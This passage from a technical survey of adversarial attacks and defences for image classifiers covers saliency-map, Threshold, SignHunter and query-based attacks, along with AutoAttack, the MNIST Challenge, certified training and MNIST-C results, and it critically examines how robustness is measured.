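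Step 2 covers 306,936 pairs when all 784 pixels are available. The attack never reverses an earlier choice, so it may change more pixels than necessary.

Papernot and colleagues computed the rates from the logits, the ten outputs just before the softmax, because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme. With probabilities, the two conditions would also coincide, since the ten probabilities add up to 1 and oᵢ must therefore equal −aᵢ. Papernot and colleagues found that logits worked better, but Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, got the opposite result on a different MNIST network. Brightening changed 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. The better choice may therefore depend on the network.

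In the main test, Papernot and colleagues tried to turn 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other classes, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. Brightening succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. If all 32 went from black to white, the L2 length of the change would be about 5.7. Cheng and Hu's ResNet-50 still had 81.6% accuracy after 40 random background changes. The two networks differ, but gradients appear to make a similar number of bright pixels far more effective, even though the saliency-map attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder.

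Attacks starting from the digits 1, 7 or 9 often succeeded, while those starting from 0, 2 or 8 were harder. The hardest target digits were 1 and 7. This fits an attack that can only add ink, since turning an 8 into a 1 would mean removing most of the 8's strokes.

Darkening pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 3.62% of pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network less information for choosing any label. Another likely reason is that the background is already black, so the attacker can darken only the inked pixels.

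Darkening can cause some error by changing only a few pixels, even if it often fails to produce a chosen label within a fixed pixel limit. Wiyatno and Xu removed the limit and counted, for each digit, only the target class that took the fewest steps. Both brightening and darkening then fooled an undefended MNIST network every time. Brightening changed 17.9 pixels on average, and darkening changed 16.9.

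Wiyatno and Xu also let the attack choose whether to brighten or darken pixels at each step, and accept any wrong label. On their standard MNIST network, it always succeeded and changed 14.9 pixels on average, with a perturbation of L2 length 3.04. When they limited each pixel's total change to 0.5 and made changes in steps of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of digits. It changed more pixels, 31.5 on average, but the L2 length fell to 1.71.

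Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 viewers online to test whether people could still read the altered digits. Each viewer saw three pictures and answered whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. On unaltered digits, 95.3% of the answers named the right digit. When pixels were brightened, 90% of answers were right if less than 14.29% of the picture had changed, and 71% were right above that. A further test varied how strongly each selected pixel changed. Viewers were about as accurate as on unaltered digits when the change was at most 0.7 in either direction, but accuracy fell to about 90% for full brightening or darkening.

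The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the test measured whether they could read the digit. Isolated white dots on a black background are easy to see. Viewers' accuracy also fell by about five points, so the changes made the digits harder to read. The reported group sizes add up to 461, more than the stated 349 viewers, perhaps because some people took part in several tests. The study supports the narrower claim that most attacked digits remain legible while the classifier returns the label the attacker chose.

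A program can also detect the dots. In these experiments, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for attacked digits than for clean ones, though Papernot and colleagues did not expect this to hold everywhere. Smoothing or thresholding the picture might not remove the dots, because a pixel changed from fully black to fully white has crossed every cut-off in between.

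## Searching within a per-pixel limit without gradients

PGD and the saliency-map attack need the classifier's parameters. An attacker who sees only its output scores can still work by trial and error, altering the picture, submitting it, and keeping the changes that lower the score of the correct class. This takes many trials, because random changes to the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) mostly cancel out. These attacks therefore differ mainly in how they choose the next change to try.

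### The Threshold Attack

Kotyan and Vargas keep the L-infinity budget of PGD but replace the gradient steps with a search. If F(x + δ) is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class after the perturbation δ, their Threshold Attack looks for the δ that solves

minimise F(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ th for every i

The limit *th* is on the 0 to 255 scale, so a limit of 1 allows each colour value to change by the smallest step in an 8-bit file. A targeted version maximises the probability of a chosen wrong class instead. Kotyan and Vargas avoided gradients because they wanted one test for all classifiers, including kinds that have no gradients.

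The search itself is a general-purpose method called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It keeps a normal distribution over perturbations and gradually moves it towards the ones that work. The distribution has a mean, which is the current best guess, an overall step size σ, and a covariance matrix, which records how much each value should vary and which values should vary together. The attack runs as follows:

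1. **Sample.** Draw a batch of candidate perturbations from the distribution.
2. **Clip.** Bring any change larger than *th* back to the limit, and any colour value outside 0 to 255 back into range.
3. **Score.** Submit each altered picture and record the probability of the correct class.
4. **Select.** Rank the candidates from lowest probability to highest and drop the worse half.
5. **Move.** Set the mean to a weighted average of the remaining candidates, with the most weight on the best.
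6. **Reshape.** Update the covariance matrix so that later samples vary more in the directions that have just succeeded.
7. **Rescale.** Increase σ if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.
8. **Repeat** until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

Suppose the limit is 10 and only one value can change. With a mean of 0 and σ = 2.5, a batch of four candidates might be 3.1, 0.4, −1.2 and −2.9, with probabilities of 0.93, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84 for the correct class. The search keeps the last two because they have the lowest probabilities, and averaging them with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 moves the mean to −2.3. A real round does this for all 3,072 values at once, but each candidate gets only one score, which gives very little information about any single value.

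Kotyan and Vargas started with σ = *th*/4 and allowed 39,200 evaluations per picture. For 3,072 values, the usual batch-size rule gives 28 candidates per round, so the limit would allow 1,400 rounds. The covariance matrix for 3,072 values has 4.7 million distinct entries, far more than 39,200 scores can determine. The reshaping step can therefore estimate the matrix only roughly, and most of the progress probably comes from moving the mean and adjusting σ.

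### Results on CIFAR-10

The companion few-pixel attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. It describes each altered pixel by five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour, so an attack on ten pixels searches over 50 numbers instead of 3,072.

Kotyan and Vargas ran both attacks on 100 random CIFAR-10 images per test. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10. These limits are in grey levels for the Threshold Attack and in pixels for the few-pixel attack. The adversarially trained network is a ResNet trained on PGD images.

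| Network | Clean accuracy | Threshold Attack, 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 | Few-pixel attack, 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.7 | 33 / 71 / 76 / 83 | 12 / 52 / 73 / 85 |
| WideResNet | 95.1 | 15 / 97 / 98 / 100 | 11 / 55 / 75 / 94 |
| Adversarially trained | 87.1 | 3 / 12 / 25 / 57 | 22 / 52 / 66 / 86 |

A change of one grey level, which nobody could see, fooled the ordinary ResNet on a third of the pictures. Adversarial training cut that to 3%. But it gave no protection against changes to ten pixels, which fooled the adversarially trained network 86% of the time and the ordinary ResNet 85% of the time. This makes sense because the PGD images used in training spread small changes over the whole picture, so the network was never trained on pictures with a few extreme pixels.

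Kotyan and Vargas also tried differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding the difference between two old ones to a third. At a limit of one grey level, it fooled the ResNet on 5% of the pictures, against 33% for CMA-ES, although its settings allowed about 307,000 evaluations. When only a single pixel could be changed, differential evolution succeeded on 24% and CMA-ES on 12%. A search can miss a successful perturbation, so all of these rates are lower limits on how often one exists.

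Single-pixel attacks also work on larger photographs, but less often. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) tested them on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 50,176 pixels each. Differential evolution changed the label on 7% of the pictures for Inception v3, 11% for VGG-16 and 15% for AlexNet, an older network where the search could make four times as many queries.

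### The case for two norms

Kotyan and Vargas argue for L0 and L-infinity limits using an unrecognisable picture with an L2 length of only 356. They compare this with 765, which they give as the largest L2 length of a one-pixel change. But 765 is the L1 norm (three colours times 255), and the largest L2 length is 442. The example still supports their argument because 356 is below both figures.

A limit on either the number of changed pixels or the size of each change rules out such pictures, but only if the limit is low. Kotyan and Vargas plot results for limits up to 127 grey levels, and at 127 an attacker can turn any photograph almost uniformly grey.

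They conclude that the two limits measure different things, since networks rank differently under them. CapsNet, a network that processes small groups of neurons as units, was fooled by 97% of Threshold Attacks at a limit of 10 but by at most 57% of ten-pixel attacks. The adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to the ten-pixel attacks. Even on the ordinary ResNet, where the two attacks succeeded about equally often at a limit of 10, about 17% of the pictures were vulnerable to only one of them.

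The samples are too small for the finer comparisons. With 100 pictures, a success rate of 33% has a margin of error of about nine points, but Kotyan and Vargas treat results as equal only if they are within five points. When they attacked a different set of pictures, the ResNet's rate at one grey level was 43% instead of 33%, and its one-pixel rate was 29% instead of 12%. That 29% is above the adversarially trained network's 22%, so there is no good evidence that adversarial training made single-pixel attacks easier. But the gap between 57% and 86% on the adversarially trained network is much too large to be due to chance.

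Both attacks rely on random sampling, so two runs of the same attack would also disagree on some pictures. Without a repeat run for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 17% comes from the difference between the norms.

Kotyan and Vargas also claim that the Threshold Attack succeeds more often than existing attacks with smaller perturbations. On the ResNet, FGSM succeeded 52% of the time and PGD 55%, both with a library's default budget of 8 grey levels. The Threshold Attack reached 74% on the same network with a limit of 3 levels. Any change within 3 levels is also within 8, so PGD must have missed many perturbations that its budget allowed. Its low success rate therefore reflects how PGD was run more than how robust the network was. One possible cause is very small cross-entropy gradients, which Croce and Hein found in confident networks. PGD also used much less computation, taking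 20 gradient steps while the Threshold Attack used up to 39,200 evaluations.

The comparison is poor evidence that the Threshold Attack beats a well-tuned PGD. It does show that a gradient-free search can help reveal when a gradient attack is failing for reasons other than the network's robustness. The case for testing both norms doesn't depend on this comparison, because the adversarially trained network's weakness to ten-pixel changes shows that robustness under one norm need not carry over to the other.

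### Estimating only the signs

CMA-ES searches for the size of every change as well as its direction. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an attacker imitating it can search for the signs alone. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) first measured how many signs have to be right. They sampled 1,000 pictures each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gave FGSM the correct signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradient entries, and chose the other signs at random. The networks then misclassified about 70% of the pictures they had originally classified correctly.

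About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so roughly 65% of all the signs were correct. The budgets were also fairly large (0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on ImageNet), and the same test did much less damage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under L2 limits. The experiment shows that a rough set of signs can be enough, but an attacker without gradients would still have to find one without knowing which coordinates belong to the top 30%.

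Their algorithm, SignHunter, starts with a guess, such as a plus for every pixel. It flips all the signs at once, then the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single pixels. After each flip it applies the full perturbation and queries the loss, and it undoes the flip if the loss is lower than the best so far. On the earlier linear classifier with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4), where the picture scores 0.13 and ε is 0.1, the search goes like this:

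| Query | Flip | Signs tried | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | + + + + | 0.13 | Starting guess |
| 2 | All | − − − − | 0.13 | Keep, no worse |
| 3 | First half | + + − − | 0.17 | Undo |
| 4 | Second half | − − + + | 0.09 | Keep |
| 5 | Pixel 1 | + − + + | 0.19 | Undo |
| 6 | Pixel 2 | − + + + | 0.03 | Keep |
| 7 | Pixel 3 | − + − + | −0.01 | Label flips |

Estimating the whole gradient of a four-pixel picture takes only five queries, so SignHunter saves none here. On an MNIST digit, its full list can take up to 2,047 flips, compared with 785 queries for the gradient. But each SignHunter query tests a complete attack, and the search stops as soon as one succeeds. If the loss is close to linear within the per-pixel limit, finishing the list gives an attack at least as good as FGSM.

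SignHunter rarely had to finish its search on an ordinary MNIST network. With ε = 0.3, it fooled the network on every picture, using 12 queries on average. After 12 queries, it is flipping blocks of 98 pixels, or three and a half rows of the picture if the pixels are ordered row by row. A typical successful perturbation therefore consists of broad lighter and darker bands, closer to a brightness change than to the fine pattern of an FGSM image.

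The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images held up much better. It was still 91.47% accurate after up to 5,000 queries per picture, while PGD with 5,000 gradient computations reduced its accuracy to 89.71%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report an average of 233 queries per successful attack, which excludes the more than nine pictures in ten on which the attacker used all 5,000 queries without success.

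### What an attack costs in queries

Query counts in recent work vary widely across networks, limits and types of feedback. On MNIST, *Mirror Descent Linearized Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Nonconvex Constrained Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) reports an untargeted attack with a non-Euclidean distance measure that succeeded on 50% of 40 images after 2,000 queries and 92.5% after 4,000. A matched Euclidean version reached only 5% and 25% after the same numbers of queries, and needed 12,000 to reach 95%. Both versions needed far more queries than SignHunter's 12, so newer attacks do not always need fewer, though the experiments differ in more than the algorithm.

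Another approach is to fit a statistical model of the loss to past queries and infer the gradient from it. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, argue that earlier methods of this kind waste queries because they choose the direction most likely to lower the objective, without considering by how much. In their example, two directions both have a 97.7% chance of lowering it, but the expected slope, if it does fall, is 2.05 in one and 0.21 in the other, and their method picks the steeper one. They report an average speed-up of 5.4 times over competing methods in black-box attacks, though this figure depends on which methods they chose for comparison.

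Roith and colleagues compared several searches on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using targeted attacks with a limit of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and up to 10,000 queries each. Natural evolution strategies (NES), consensus-based optimisation and diagonal CMA all succeeded every time. NES adds random noise patterns to the picture, weights each pattern by the resulting score and averages them to estimate the gradient. Consensus-based optimisation keeps a group of candidates that drift towards their weighted average, with random jitter that shrinks as they come together. Diagonal CMA is a form of CMA-ES that learns how much each value should vary but ignores how values vary together.

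| Search | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus-based optimisation | 494 | 310 |
| Diagonal CMA | 840 | 645 |
| NES | 1,823 | 1,786 |

Judging by these counts, the 39,200 evaluations in the Threshold Attack were probably far more than most pictures on an undefended network need. The ranking doesn't hold for harder tasks. In targeted attacks on ImageNet with Inception v3, consensus-based optimisation failed more often than NES and needed more queries on average (14,478 against 10,164).

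Against the adversarially trained MNIST network, extra queries reduce accuracy very little. Roith and colleagues used up to a million queries per image at ε = 0.3 and reduced accuracy to 88.53%. Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% with the same limit. Croce and Hein's run with 5,000 queries had reduced it to 88.6%, so if the networks were the same, 200 times as many queries lowered accuracy by only about a third of a point more.

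Attacks need even more queries when the classifier returns only a label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that a targeted attack in this setting usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries. In its test on ImageNet, with a limit of 16/255, the existing Sign Flip Attack took 10,522 queries on average. Starting that attack from a perturbation computed on a substitute, the image-and-text model CLIP, cut the average to 2,350, and half of the pictures needed no more than 12 queries. Most of that reduction comes from transfer, since a good starting perturbation needs little further searching.

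## Measuring the attacks on handwritten digits

When a million queries fail to change a label, there may be no misclassified picture within the budget, or the search may have missed it. In *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) define true accuracy under attack as the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on this figure.

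### A sound test, step by step

An experimenter who wants that upper limit to be close to the truth can proceed as follows.

1. State the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. A budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 76.5 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255.
2. Run the classifier on the unaltered pictures. Those it gets wrong count as errors already and need no attack.
3. Attack every remaining picture with several attacks that work differently, and give each attack that starts from a random point several starts.
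4. Check each result. Every pixel must lie between 0 and 1 and within the budget of its original value, and the label must be wrong.
5. Count a picture as lost if any attack from any start produced a valid result.
6. Report the accuracy on unaltered pictures next to the accuracy under attack.

AutoAttack follows the same logic but needs no tuning. Croce and Hein run Auto-PGD once on the cross-entropy loss, then run a targeted Auto-PGD and a targeted search for the smallest perturbation, each against nine wrong classes, which on MNIST means every wrong digit. Each run takes 100 steps. They also run Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

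The targeted runs of Auto-PGD use a variant of the DLR loss:

Targeted DLR = −(z_true − z_target) / (z_first − (z_third + z_fourth)/2)

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant when the true class has the largest logit and the target has the third largest. In that case the original denominator, z_first − z_third, equals the numerator, so the loss would be −1 for every such picture and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, so passing it is a reason to try stronger attacks.

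### One set of counts, five rates

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test digits correctly. One attack changes the labels of 200 of those 900, and a second changes 180, including 110 that the first also changes. Together they change 200 + 180 − 110 = 270. Accuracy is 70% under the first attack and 72% under the second, but 63% when a digit counts as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

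Suppose also that the experimenter had tried to make the classifier assign each of the nine wrong labels to each of the 900 digits, and had succeeded with exactly three labels for each of the 270 digits misclassified under attack. The experimenter could then report five different rates from the same experiment.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |
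| Error rate under attack | 370 / 1,000 | 37% |
| Success rate on correctly labelled digits | 270 / 900 | 30% |
| New errors among all digits | 270 / 1,000 | 27% |
| Success rate per targeted attempt | 810 / 8,100 | 10% |

The usual success rate is the third, because an attacker achieves nothing on a digit that the classifier already gets wrong. An error rate of 37% includes digits that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack. The error rate and the success rate differ by about a percentage point for a good MNIST network, but they can differ widely for a photograph classifier with 75% clean accuracy. The 97.10% that Papernot and colleagues reported for their saliency-map attack is a rate per targeted attempt, and the 89.4% in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is an error rate, so the two attacks can't be ranked by these numbers.

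A third measure needs no fixed budget. It is the median, over all correctly labelled pictures, of the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. For half of the pictures, the attack succeeds at or below that median. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the search for FGSM, which first tries a series of budgets and then repeatedly halves the interval around the smallest successful one. Halving alone could miss the smallest successful budget, because a one-step attack may succeed at a small budget and fail at a larger one.

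The median also depends on which digits are counted. In the invented test, the attack succeeds within the budget on only 270 of 900 digits, so the median over all 900 is above the budget. The median over the 270 successes is within the budget, and it would be even smaller for a weak attack that succeeded only on the easiest digits. Taking the median only over successes can therefore make a worse attack look better.

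### Where 0.25 and 0.3 come from

Goodfellow and colleagues quantify their ink-or-no-ink argument in a footnote to the 2014 paper, where they expect a classifier to handle perturbations "within a range of width 0.5". A limit of 0.25 in each direction gives that width.

With a budget of ε, an attacker can lighten a digit's black background to ε and darken its white strokes to 1 − ε, which leaves a gap of 1 − 2ε between them. The gap is 0.5 at a budget of 0.25, 0.4 at 0.3 and 0.2 at 0.4. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. Mądry and colleagues used this to dismiss a published accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7. No classifier can reach 70% when an attacker can make all the images identical, so the figure could only reflect a weak attack, in this case FGSM.

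Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their network with a budget of 0.3, and later work on MNIST mostly kept that value so that results would be comparable. The gap argument rules out 0.5 but gives no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.25 or 0.35. The exact value still matters, because their network's accuracy starts to fall sharply at budgets just above 0.3.

### Four years of attacks on one network

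With ordinary training, the network was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% accurate under FGSM at 0.3. After training on PGD images, it was 98.8% accurate on clean digits, and the first paper reported more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. Accuracy fell as the attacker did more work, from 95.6% under FGSM to 91.8% under a single PGD run of 100 steps and 89.3% under 20 such runs per digit.

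Mądry and colleagues then invited others to find stronger attacks in the *MNIST Challenge* (2017). Entrants submitted an attacked copy of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and were scored by the network's accuracy on that copy. The organisers published the training code and the architecture but at first kept the trained weights secret, so entrants had to rely on attacks transferring from substitute networks.

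The best transfer attack, which used a second network to generate the perturbations, reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%. PGD on three independently trained copies of the robust network came second, with 93.54%. PGD on one publicly released robust network reduced accuracy only to 97.79%, so an entrant who tried only that attack would have overestimated the secret network's robustness.

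The organisers released the weights in October 2017 and kept a leaderboard for white-box attacks until May 2022. The table lists some of the first entries and the later records.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on a logit difference, best target class | 88.85% |
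| January 2019 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack, several settings merged | 88.56% |
| February 2019 | Adaptive version of the same attack | 88.06% |
| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The challenge network is probably not the exact network in the paper, since 50 restarts reduced its accuracy slightly less than 20 restarts reduced that of the paper's network. Restarts alone reduced the challenge network's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. New methods developed over nearly four years reduced it by another 1.62 points, or 162 of the 10,000 digits.

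AutoAttack is consistent with these results. One of its four attacks, Square Attack, reduced accuracy to 88.6% by itself, so the full set can leave accuracy no higher than that. Several later leaderboard entries reduced it further, as expected of attacks tuned to a single network.

The slow decline suggests, but doesn't establish, that the true figure is not far below 88%. The leaderboard also scores each submission separately. If a digit counted as misclassified whenever any submission fooled the network, the figure would be no higher than 88.00%, and probably a little lower.

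In *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019), Wang, Chen and colleagues describe an attack that estimates how the network behaves across a whole region around the current picture and steps towards the worst part of it. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, it found on average 47% more adversarial examples than PGD, and they warn that even 100,000 random starts may miss some. The advantage was much smaller on the challenge network, where their best entry caused errors on 11.58% of the digits, about 12% more than the 10.38% for PGD with 50 restarts.

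### Proofs and failed attacks

Proofs approach the true accuracy from below, because every picture that a verifier proves safe must count as correct. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works in three steps:

1. Replace each pixel by the interval of values the attacker can give it.
2. Compute, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take.
3. Accept the picture as proved if the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

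The four-pixel linear classifier from the section on FGSM gave its picture a score of 0.13. An attack with a budget of 0.05 can change that score by at most 0.07, so the score stays between 0.06 and 0.20 and no attack at that budget can flip the label. At a budget of 0.1, the score can range from −0.01 to 0.27, so the proof no longer holds, and FGSM does flip the label.

In a deep network, the proof can fail even when the label is safe. Suppose two units copy a pixel that may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such overestimates build up over the layers.

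Complete verifiers remove the slack by splitting the problem into smaller cases until each is settled. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the difficult cases often can't be settled with a reasonable amount of computation. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures with a finished proof, is therefore a lower limit on true accuracy under attack.

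A verifier can usually prove robustness on only a few digits when a network is trained only on PGD images. Certified training makes a network easier to verify by computing the loss from worst-case intervals instead of attacked images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) raised certified accuracy on MNIST to 91.95% at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Croce and Hein (2020) report a proven lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy for the most resistant MNIST network they tested.

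| Network, budget 0.3 | Evidence | True accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge network of Mądry and colleagues | Best attack up to 2021 | At most 88.00% |
| Interval-trained network, 2018 | Proof | At least 91.95% |
| Most resistant network in Croce and Hein's tests, 2020 | Proof | At least 93.32% |

If the proven lower limit on one network's accuracy under attack is higher than the upper limit on another's, the first network is more robust, and no later attack can reverse that. By this test, the 2018 network is more robust on these digits than the challenge network. Agrawal and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a network whose units respond only to their most deviant inputs. At a budget of 0.2, they proved an accuracy above 83%, which was higher than the accuracy of their adversarially trained ReLU networks under known attacks. Both kinds of network read the digit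 as a flat list of pixels, so the result is little evidence about convolutional networks.

Progress at 0.3 seems to have slowed. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues compared certified training methods after tuning them all with the same automatic procedure, and the results on MNIST at 0.3 were so close that they think performance has probably hit a barrier. The best proved figure today is therefore unlikely to be far above 93.32%. At 0.1 the problem is nearly solved. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 98.25% and a clean accuracy of 98.86% for interval bound propagation.

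Kaulen and colleagues also object to quoting one certified figure per method. Certified training generally lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and changing a few settings can raise one figure while lowering the other. They instead compared each method's whole curve of trade-offs, and often found settings that beat the published ones on both figures. By that standard, part of the apparent progress in earlier papers came from better tuning.

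### When people see a different digit

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the original label is still correct for every picture within the budget. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested that assumption by reversing the usual attack. They changed a digit so that people would read it as a different digit, and checked whether the network kept its old answer. They call a picture that fools the network in this way an invariance-based adversarial example.

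The method never consults the network under test. For a given test digit, it works as follows:

1. Take training digits of other classes and shift, rotate, shear and resize them slightly.
2. Find the transformed digit that lies closest to the test digit.
3. Move the test digit towards it as far as the budget allows.

Step 2 of the L-infinity attack is limited to classes that had given convincing results, so a 1 moves towards a 7 or a 4. The L0 attack adds a step that groups the changed pixels into clusters and keeps only the clusters that seem to matter, which leaves an average of 25.9 changed pixels.

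Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. All the viewers gave the same label to 98 of 100 ordinary digits, and over 90% of them agreed on the other two. The paper reports that the L0 attack changed the human label in 55% of cases and the L-infinity attack, at 0.3, in 21%. Its text also gives lower counts of 48 and 14 out of 100, for digits on which at least 70% of viewers agreed on one new label. The higher figures probably count any digit whose most common label changed.

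When people changed a digit's label after the L-infinity attack, neither the PGD-trained network nor the undefended one ever gave the new label. This first test therefore gave no sign that training for robustness had made the network less likely to match people's labels at a perturbation limit of 0.3.

The same five researchers repeated the comparison with a different undefended network, a ResNet-18, and added a budget of 0.4. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports how often each network gave the new human label.

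| Attack | Digits with a new human label | Undefended network agrees | Network PGD-trained at 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The percentages at 0.3 are based on about 21 digits, so 33% means seven digits. The comparison at 0.4 exceeds the budget that the trained network was meant to withstand. A series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4 provides better evidence. Networks trained at larger budgets agreed less with people, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed less than the undefended network did.

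One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor. People saw a different digit in 26% of cases at 0.3 and in 88% at 0.4. The automatic method had therefore badly underestimated how many digits can change at 0.4.

Even a network with a valid robustness proof can misclassify the hand-made digits. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but the label that people chose only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same within the budget, and for most digits, that answer is wrong for some image within a budget of 0.4.

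The same reasoning applies, with less force, at 0.3. If 26% of digits can become another digit within that budget and a network provably keeps its answer for 93.32%, at least 19% of all digits must be in both groups. For each of those, the network must misclassify some allowed picture. The 26% comes from only 50 digits and has a margin of error of about 12 points, but it is a lower limit, since a more skilful editor might have changed more. The last few points of accuracy at 0.3 are therefore a doubtful goal. Jacobsen and colleagues add that a single budget for all digits may be hard to justify, because some pairs of classes are much easier to turn into each other than others.

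Tramèr and colleagues think a network can be too robust and still do well on the test set because MNIST lets it rely on regularities that have little to do with reading digits. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives perturbations of 0.4. When they trained networks on digits that an attacker had also rotated and shifted, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

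### The brightness test in MNIST-C

A brightness change leaves the digit readable but may move every background pixel by more than 0.3. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 fixed alterations to the MNIST test digits, including a brightness change, blur, fog, rotation and dotted lines.

The tests covered an ordinary convolutional network and three trained against attacks, two with PGD and one with a second network that generates perturbations. They also covered a capsule network and ABS, which models how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. The last column gives the average accuracy across clean digits and all 15 alterations.

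| Network | Clean | Brightness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.22% | 97.32% | 91.21% |
| PGD-trained, first design | 98.40% | 44.64% | 80.06% |
| PGD-trained, second design | 98.45% | 10.36% | 78.86% |
| Second design, trained against a generator | 98.93% | 31.03% | 81.14% |
| Capsule network | 99.39% | 19.67% | 77.60% |
| ABS | 98.99% | 98.08% | 82.46% |

Brightening lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about two points and one PGD-trained network's accuracy to chance level. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that found that the robust network of Mądry and colleagues in effect applies a cut-off near 0.5 to its input. If brightening lifts the background past the cut-off, ink and background end up with the same value.

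This explanation probably doesn't cover every failure in the table. The capsule network had no adversarial training and still fell below 20%. The PGD-trained networks did match the ordinary network on random shot noise, and they beat it by about 13 points on pictures reduced to their edges, where the ordinary network was only 67.17% accurate.

The results don't contradict the accuracy measured at 0.3, since the benchmark doesn't limit alterations to that size, but they undermine any reading of that accuracy as general robustness. The contrast is more striking because Mu and Gilmer chose and tuned the alterations to be hard for convolutional networks with ordinary training, yet the ordinary network had the best average.

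A defender who expects brightened digits can train for them. Fine-tuning the ordinary network on brightened digits raised its accuracy on them to 99.33%. Fine-tuning it instead on the 30 other alterations in a larger set lowered its accuracy on brightened digits to 94.99%, so training on many other kinds of change did not help with brightening.

### From digits to photographs

*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three architectures, each trained once on MNIST and once on CIFAR-10. The MNIST versions were more robust at every stage of training, except that the two ResNet-50 versions tied after the first pass through the data. Some of the robustness measured on MNIST therefore comes from the digits and the task rather than from the network or its defence.

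Certified accuracy falls sharply from MNIST to photographs, even with smaller perturbation budgets. The 2018 paper that proved 91.95% on MNIST at 0.3 proved about 32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or about 0.03. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it proved about 6% at 1/255, less than a seventieth of the MNIST budget. Later methods have improved the photograph results, but a method's high certified accuracy on MNIST doesn't indicate how well it would do on other datasets.

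An effect can even reverse from one dataset to another. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on MNIST-C, but Mu and Gilmer note that it had improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corresponding benchmark of altered photographs. A brightness cut-off near 0.5 is useful only when few pixels are grey.

A defence's failure on MNIST is more informative than its success. Jacobsen and colleagues call MNIST a poor dataset for studying defences in general, but say it gives defences based on norm limits their best chance because its classes are well separated and its pixels are nearly binary. A defence that fails against modest perturbations on digits is therefore unlikely to work on photographs, while success on digits shows only that it works in the easiest case.

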